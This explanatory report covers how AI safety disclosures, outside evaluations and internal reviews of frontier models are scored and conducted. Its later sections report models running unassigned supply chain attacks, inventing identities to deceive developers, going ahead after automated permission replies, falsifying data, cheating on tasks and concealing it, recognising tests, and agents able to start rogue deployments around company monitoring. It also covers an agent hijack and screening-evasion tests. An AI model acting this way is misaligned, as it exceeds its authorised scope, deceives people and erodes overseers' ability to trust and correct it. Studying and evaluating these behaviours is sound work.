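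The reports scored highest on describing their limitations (1.30) and the scope of the evaluation (1.25). They scored much lower on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35), and lowest on integrity (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information on access. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether an evaluator found no problems because there were none or because the company gave it very little access.

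The outside groups were no more open about integrity than the developers. Only three reports earned any points for it, two from Google and one from Cohere. The reports by METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute scored zero. These groups may have disclosed their funding elsewhere, but someone reading only the reports wouldn't have known about it.

Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly a report described its methods. A report could earn full marks for review by stating that no one had reviewed it and explaining why. Average scores for Google's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so how open the company appeared depended heavily on which document a researcher picked.

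*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a more detailed standard for benchmarks that test a model's abilities related to chemical and biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as the number of questions, the safeguards active during the test, human experts' scores, and the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the reporting independently, and the three authors then settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object.

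| Report | Most criteria at least partly met for any one test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The companies could do much better by copying one another. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in the three reports met the criterion in part or in full. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, fully described how testers got the best performance out of the model, or stated concretely what result would prove its conclusion wrong. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 still did not state such a result in November 2026.

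Such details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, using a format with one correct answer per question. This suggested no progress. When SecureBio tested both models on a harder version that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's o3 report would therefore have missed a real improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. This wasn't concealment, because OpenAI had disclosed its format and SecureBio published its recommended method only later.

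Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others. On one test, the experts had faced a harder version than the model did, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, readers learn far more from a comparison with experts than from one with earlier Gemini models.

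This study is small and now more than a year old. It covers three of the most detailed reports of its time, all written before the standard came out, and leaves out red teaming and experiments on how much a model helps people. McCaslin was also the lead author of the standard. The findings are most useful as a list of omissions to check for in newer cards, since companies may have fixed some of them.

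### Grading whole companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to a model's effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall in the average score comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, says the researchers made several indicators harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.5.

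Some companies, however, disclosed less than before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, although the new indicators make it hard to say how much of each drop reflects less openness.

The scores also reflect how much effort a company put into the exercise. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those, including Anthropic and xAI, for which the researchers had to gather the information. This weakens the ranking, but asking companies to take part can be useful to the public. In 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators because the researchers asked for it.

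Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluation results but not enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Without this information, it is hard to know what a score measures, because a model can score well by remembering answers from its training data.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

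Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. No company scored above a D+ in planning for existential risks, the weakest area. The reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development.

The index usefully looks beyond company paperwork to include safety benchmark results, major incidents and military uses of AI. But the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The index also counts whether companies answered the institute's survey and whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Readers can learn something about a company's attitude from those choices, but little about whether its safeguards work.

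### Late and missing cards

Studies of published reports leave out missing ones, and some reports are missing for weeks or months after a model's release. Google's detailed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Reed and colleagues scored, came out on June 27, 2025, three months after the model. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a system card and published one in August. Reed and colleagues also noted that some companies had no report on their flagship model, or one with too little detail to compare. Their sample therefore makes the industry look more open than it was.

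Google and xAI now publish more, as their documents on Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.20 show. But the Future of Life Institute still found that xAI had no data on automated AI research and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Under SB 53, a large developer that publishes no report could now face a fine as well as criticism.

### Where the scores disagree

The two company indices agree about the weakest performers but differ sharply on some others.

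| Company | Transparency (Wan and colleagues, December 2025) | Safety practices (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Top group | Not graded |
| Anthropic | Middle group | C+ |
| OpenAI | Middle group | C |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | Middle group | C |
| Meta | Middle group | D+ |
| Alibaba (Alibaba Cloud) | Middle group | D- |
| DeepSeek | Middle group | F |
| xAI | Bottom group | F |
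| Mistral | Bottom group | F |

DeepSeek's results depend heavily on which questions are asked. It is in the same transparency group as Anthropic, but it failed the safety index, whose reviewers noted that it had no full safety framework. A company can earn transparency points for describing its data or hardware without explaining how it would handle a dangerous model. In Staufer and colleagues' study, which focused on evaluations, DeepSeek's report on its R1 model tied for the lowest score of all 20.

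Meta's transparency score fell by almost half in 2025, but its safety grade rose from a D to a D+ in summer 2026. These results could both be accurate for their dates, since the transparency index covered Llama 4 and the safety grade came after Meta had published a more detailed safety framework.

OpenAI's scores depend on whether researchers assess its promises or its conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' written policies, gave OpenAI 25% for having third parties replicate its evaluations. OpenAI's policy promises outside evaluation only when the company decides that a release warrants deeper testing and that the work is feasible. The Future of Life Institute, which looked at what OpenAI did, praised its external testing. Both matter because a company can stop voluntary work at any time.

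IBM's high score shows that a company can disclose far more than most developers do. But IBM sells mainly to businesses and isn't racing to build the most capable model, so it may have less to lose by revealing its methods.

### Why an open company may not be a safe one

A disclosure score rewards a company for publishing a result, whether the result is good or bad. For example, OpenAI became more open when it reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, even though the result meant that the model was harder to oversee. A company with excellent safeguards would score badly if it didn't disclose them. Companies can also learn what an index counts and publish it without changing how they build or test models.

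Broader grades have a similar problem. In the summer 2026 safety index, OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of evaluations and worked with outside testers. About five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's tests. The experts may have been right that OpenAI tested more thoroughly than its rivals, but their grade couldn't show whether the company could contain the models it was testing.

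These scores are more useful for judging how much a reader has to take on trust. A reader has little reason to rely on a card's claim that a model falls below a biological weapons threshold if the card omits the human baseline, the safeguards in force during testing and the result that would have changed the company's conclusion. If the card includes all three, outsiders can at least check the reasoning, but someone outside the company has to test the model to find out whether the reported test results are right.

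## Tests by outside evaluators before release

Outside evaluators can check a developer's results, but the developer decides which version of the model they get, for how long and with which protections switched off. It also usually reads the findings before the public does. Even so, evaluators have shown that models can break into simulated company networks, outscore virologists on laboratory questions and attack targets that no one assigned, though showing what a model can't do is much harder.

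### What OpenAI asks outsiders to do

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside work. One is independent evaluation, in which outsiders apply their own methods to an early version of the model. Before releasing GPT-5, for example, OpenAI arranged such tests of hacking, deception, laboratory planning and long autonomous tasks.

In a methodology review, outsiders examine the company's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its staff had trained the model further to see whether a malicious user could bring it up to the High tier in biology or hacking. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that experiment, so reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some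 recommendations. But as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a methodology review can't catch mistakes that only show up when someone runs the tests.

In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and fill in surveys. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biologists worked through scenarios with a "helpful-only" version, which also answers harmful requests. They scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

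Outsiders choose the methods only in an independent evaluation. In the other two forms, they supply advice or data that the company then interprets. A system card that mentions external experts could refer to any of the three, so it helps to check who designed the test.

### The contract, the model and the calendar

Outside testing starts with a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, under which evaluators may use their results for noncommercial research but need the company's written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the output of any model, or version of a model, that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date. If a test went so badly that the company shelved the model, the results would stay secret unless OpenAI agreed to disclose them. The same applies to helpful-only versions, which OpenAI never releases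 to the public.

OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such reviews, so the approval clause doesn't prevent all publication. But the excerpts do not limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval.

Under its own rules, the evaluator SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for redaction but gives them no authority to hide unfavorable findings. It also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. These are good rules, but they can't override a contract SecureBio has signed. Outsiders can't easily check whether a contract conflicts with the rules, because OpenAI's definition of confidential information includes the terms of the agreement.

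The developer gives evaluators a version of the model, often a near-final one. Evaluators measuring its underlying abilities ask for the filters to be off, since an attacker might get around them or steal the weights. Those testing what an ordinary user could get out of the model need the filters on. A good result in one setup doesn't imply a good result in the other.

SecureBio also has to keep developers from training models on its tests. It keeps some questions entirely private, doesn't give developers the answers, and reports only overall scores so that developers can't work on individual tasks.

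Time is often the tightest limit. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice of a release. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described how long good tests take. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Manual work adds another one to two weeks. The deepest assessments can take several weeks because they involve full expert red teaming and sometimes experiments comparing people working with and without the model.

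AISI planned to run the longer tests when the shorter ones turned up something worrying. An evaluator with two weeks' notice who found a serious problem would have no time to investigate it properly unless the company delayed the launch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators can only choose which terms to accept. He wants laws to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

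### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. After an update on May 13, the figure was 6 of 10, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Safety News*.

According to a summary of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), and its performance was still improving at that limit, so a higher limit might have produced more successes. On the other hand, the network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

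Ten attempts also leave a lot to chance. Suppose the model has the same probability *p* of success on every attempt. A standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps each value of *p* for which the observed rate of 0.3 is no more than 1.96 standard errors away:

|0.3 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10)

Solving for *p* shows that the model's true success rate on this network could plausibly have been anywhere from about 11% to 60%. For 6 successes in 10, the range is 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the first. Even if the model's ability hadn't changed, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The improvement between April and May may have been real, but these counts are weak evidence for it.

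Whether this uncertainty matters depends on what the risk tier requires. If the threshold is whether a model can complete such an attack without help, one success is enough to show that it can, at least on this network. The exact rate also matters little if an attacker can keep trying, because even at 11% per attempt, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 69% of the time. On a well-defended network, though, a failed attempt might alert the security staff, so the difference between 11% and 60% would matter a lot.

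Small samples are much worse at showing that a model falls below a threshold. If Mythos Preview had failed all ten attempts, its true success rate could still have been as high as 28%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, AISI would have needed about 300 failures in a row.

All ten attempts were on one network, The Last Ones, so the interval doesn't account for differences between that network and others. Even 300 attempts would have measured the model's performance only on that network. To learn how a model does against companies in general, evaluators need more networks as well as more runs.

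### A harder network

AISI had concluded that tests on undefended networks would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

The simulated company does sensitive research and has separate corporate, management and research systems. AISI told the models to gain control of the research systems but did not plant a route through the company's defenses, so the models had to find their own. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

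This difference is too large to be due to chance. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with true rates from 76% to 100%. But AISI had misconfigured the network's router, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models still had no login credentials, but they effectively started inside the network. The next version will test starts inside and outside the network separately.

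Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits of the test. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and AISI had disabled one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, but also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

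The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At the higher price, 300 runs would cost about $129,000, less than half the lowest estimate for the most basic audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*, so money alone doesn't explain small samples. Time is a more serious constraint, since GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, though evaluators with enough computers can do many runs at once. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that helps evaluators allocate runs to where the results are most uncertain.

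AISI published these findings on December 1, almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was too late to inform the decision to release it. The findings can still inform later decisions about access and safeguards.

### Attacks that no one assigned

AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but on the different question of whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. It put the model in simulations of difficult hacking tests where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generated the responses from the simulated internet, so Astra couldn't reach real systems. This was a sensible precaution because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions in separate AISI runs with live internet access, as OpenAI disclosed.

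With its cyber filters off, Astra completed an unassigned supply chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

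AISI's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's decoy test, in which Sol often attacked targets outside its assignment and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at staying within its authorized scope, but in AISI's scenario Astra went out of scope more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI planted two particular services, while AISI simulated open-source projects on the internet. It matters that outsiders design some tests themselves, because an evaluator who had only repeated OpenAI's test would probably have confirmed its conclusion.

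The instructions also made a big difference. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The 12% rate is well below the 29.2% that AISI published 25 days after the card. AISI was running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the two figures may come from different sets of runs. Anyone who quotes either figure should say which instructions the model had.

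Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply. It sometimes went ahead anyway, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was automated. A user who saw only the request might have thought the model was being careful.

Apollo Research ran even more simulations in its three days of testing. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. The table compares the precision of several of these results, using the Wilson method throughout.

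| Result | Count | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra completes Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra attacks outside targets, instructions silent on internet access | 60 of 499 | 12% | 9% to 15% |
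| GPT-6 Astra attacks outside targets, instructions more clearly rule out the internet | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra falsifies data in Apollo's task | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.11% to 0.27% |

Apollo's estimate is the most precise, but Apollo said such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Apollo had little time, and the model often showed evaluation awareness. AISI also considers the main limit on its results to be that Astra may have recognized the simulation. More runs reduce the uncertainty about what a model does in a simulation, but they don't show whether it would do the same elsewhere.

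### When scoring decides the result

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. The strictest scoring gave 11.3 hours, a more lenient method gave 71 hours, and the most lenient gave more than 270 hours.

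Cheating is common enough in other tests to cause the same problem. AISI counts a model as cheating if it takes an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Models often didn't admit to cheating when AISI asked them afterwards.

If METR counts every cheating run as a failure, it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, but counting those runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. The strict score, which counts cheating as failure, seems more relevant to a tier based on how much research a model can automate, since a faked result doesn't advance research. Cheating may be part of the danger when a tier is based on the harm a model could do while pursuing a goal. A company should choose the scoring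 method before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick the time horizon that puts the model in the tier it wants.

### A week of biology tests

SecureBio (2026) had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters, but the model itself could still refuse requests. SecureBio tested the model with question sets, tasks that required software tools, and about 22 hours of conversation with three biologists with doctorates.

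The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. The newer version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and any of the human experts who took the test. Many of those experts answered only some of the questions, so the comparison with them isn't exact. But the result is strong evidence that GPT-5.5 knew a great deal about laboratory work.

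The tests with software tools were less conclusive. GPT-5.5 refused most of the protein design tasks, leaving few results to score. It sometimes refused and then gave much of the answer, so a simple count of refusals would have made it look safer than it was. SecureBio didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get around the refusals, and said it was uncertain how robust they were.

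OpenAI gave SecureBio both the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol and a helpful-only version. One task was to design genetic sequences that get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the launch candidate refused, while the helpful-only version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded, using a method that would be inconvenient in practice. With only the launch candidate, SecureBio could not have learned from this task how capable the model was.

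SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of organizations. Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of the safe prompts. A company's case for releasing a model in a high tier depends on results like these, so they are more useful before the first customers get access.

### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

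In July 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing center, worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in an AI agent product. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made both unexploitable. Its staff then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

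A flaw like this is easier to act on than a benchmark score, because the developer can fix it and the evaluator can then try the attack again. A 50% success rate is enough to justify a fix, even if the sample is small. But the finding has little bearing on the product's risk tier, since a badly secured product can contain a model with modest abilities. The finding also shows that evaluators with early access may still discover flaws late.

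### Using outside results in a tier decision

Irregular's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company could go wrong by relying on one outside result. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* notes that most of the medium and hard challenges also remained unsolved.

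Hardened targets are central to OpenAI's definition of Critical, so someone could have used Irregular's results to argue for the lower tier, High. OpenAI's own experts got a different result when they gave Astra up to 64 helper agents, the source code of its targets and a goal, but no ideas of their own. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, though the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke through the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

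Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened", and they gave the model different tools and resources. Their results support different tiers but don't contradict each other. OpenAI was right to give more weight to the successful attacks, since an ability that appears in one well-run test exists even if it doesn't appear in another. The same rule should apply when the company finds nothing and an outsider succeeds.

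A few days of outside testing would be a much weaker basis for placing a model in a lower tier. AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that the science was too new for an evaluation to certify a system as safe, and that even the Zero Energy results showed only minimum capabilities. An outside test that finds nothing can still add some support to a company's argument, particularly if the evaluator had a helpful-only version and plenty of time.

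### What these tests don't cover

These evaluators tested a model or a product, so their results don't show how well the company is governed or how hard it would be to steal the model's weights. In their tests, AISI, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular didn't check the internal controls that OpenAI describes in Astra's system card.

Tests done before a model's release may also come after the company has started using it. OpenAI's staff used Astra before its release, and the company based some of its public safeguards on that experience. An outside evaluator who receives a near-final model can't prevent harm that an earlier version causes inside the company.

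The released model may also differ from the one the evaluators tested. SecureBio based its main results for GPT-5.6 Sol on a version that it described as "stated to be" representative of the launch candidate, and it had to rely on OpenAI for that claim.

A company can build new products on a model without changing the model itself. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. Tests of separate tasks may not show how an agent behaves when it runs continuously. AISI's *Early lessons* suggests retesting a system when its developer adds tools, lets it handle longer inputs or releases a major update. When testing is voluntary, however, the developer decides whether the evaluators get the new version.

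## Reviews by evaluators inside the company

In 2025 Anthropic began showing METR unpublished evidence about its models so that METR could review the company's arguments about risk. METR's first three reviews found errors and weak arguments that readers of the public reports would have struggled to spot, although METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion each time. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. This allows a closer look, particularly at Anthropic, but so far outsiders can judge only the terms of the agreements.

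### The first review

Anthropic's first sabotage risk report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage risk is the danger that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant a hidden flaw in code it writes for Anthropic, poison the training data of future models, or copy its own weights to an outside server. Anthropic considered nine routes like these and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't hide their reasoning on such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

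According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the unredacted report, a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, samples of data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below its autonomy threshold. The review took almost ten weeks, while evaluators who test a model before release often get one or two.

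METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training hadn't penalized the model for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought. A model that receives such penalties may learn to stop mentioning bad behavior but continue it. Anthropic first answered that such penalties had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that they might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

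To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees in private. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview offers little protection against a false answer. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

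METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden motives. Anthropic argued that a model would need to reason in words to plan a deception, which would give its monitors a chance to notice. METR replied that some of this might not require written reasoning, because a model could learn through training to stay silent about a bad goal or to recognize a test, much as a person acts on instinct. METR still thought this was unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited, but that reason becomes weaker as models become more capable.

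An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had since improved its report.

### Sound conclusions on weak evidence

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, again concluded that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared five passages redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed with the conclusion, but was uncertain about one of the four supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

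METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognize many of the test scenarios as artificial, so good behavior in them wasn't very informative. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught, which meant the assessment could have missed worse misbehavior too. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't searched for cheating in quite the same way for both models.

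The other big weakness was Anthropic's evidence about what the model couldn't do, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Three first answered that the model could likely be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two that it already could. According to Anthropic, all five changed their answers after the company contacted them. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model could be made to do this within three months.

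METR examined this survey more closely in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers a broader report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question during the follow-up, so Anthropic's summary of the result was inaccurate. The answer options were also too coarse, since the lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50%". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 45%, the survey would have given the same reassuring result.

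METR added that AI could be dangerous without replacing researchers entirely. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of the research, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. Those months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but no company has such evidence on the day it releases a model. If Anthropic had used the same survey to justify a launch, a reviewer would have had much less reason to agree.

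The reviews changed Anthropic's reports. After METR sent its first draft on Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised its argument, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. For the February report, METR wrote one review of the text it had received and another that assumed corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review.

Anthropic's private answers also affected METR's view in ways that readers of the risk report couldn't have foreseen. For instance, the company told METR that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

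Anthropic checked each review for confidential information before METR published it. For the two 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although METR was free to say that a review was under way. Anthropic made very little use of this control. METR rephrased one minor point about how Opus 4.6 was trained, which didn't affect any major conclusion. But METR agreed with Anthropic overall in both cases, so these reviews don't show how the company would have used its veto if METR had called a model dangerous.

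### One assessment of four companies

METR's reviews of Anthropic started from the company's own argument, but for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. Each also shared nonpublic information about how its staff used and monitored AI and how quickly its models were improving. METR also drew on an exercise in which one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways around the company's monitoring of AI agents.

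METR investigated whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a model runs inside the company for its own purposes and without permission. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, models had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments at all four companies. However, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an automated summary of METR's report, says the agents couldn't have made these deployments highly robust. A company that noticed one would presumably have had a good chance of shutting it down.

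METR designed the exercise so that it could be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies approved which nonpublic information it could disclose. The public therefore can't easily tell from the joint report whether one company was much more exposed than the others.

### Six METR employees at Anthropic

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its next risk report, published in August 2026, that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer needs access to the systems themselves to find such a gap, because the company's account of its safeguards is unlikely to reveal a gap that the company doesn't know about.

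On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six people from METR employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the neural network). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk.

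Most of the restrictions seem harmless, but the one on architecture could matter. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model didn't do an unusual amount of computation between visible words. A model that did could reason without writing its reasoning down, and monitors that read its chain of thought would miss it. If a future design worked this way, METR might again have to rely on what the company told it.

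Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's publication of its own findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only on narrow grounds, which UA.News says include customer data, privileged legal information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms came out of a negotiation, and earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

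Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- **First tier:** narrow investigations, whose results the evaluator can publish only with Anthropic's approval.
- **Second tier:** more information, and publication without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge.
- **Third tier:** access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier. METR is the only evaluator here so far.

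SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Some caution makes sense with weapons research, but redactions could deal with the danger. Requiring the company's approval also lets it block criticism. If Anthropic refused permission, SecureBio would find it hard to follow its policy of not letting developers hide unfavorable findings.

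Anthropic is also working on an agreement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty would evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic says its partnerships, except the one with METR, are at an early stage.

### OpenAI's four agreements

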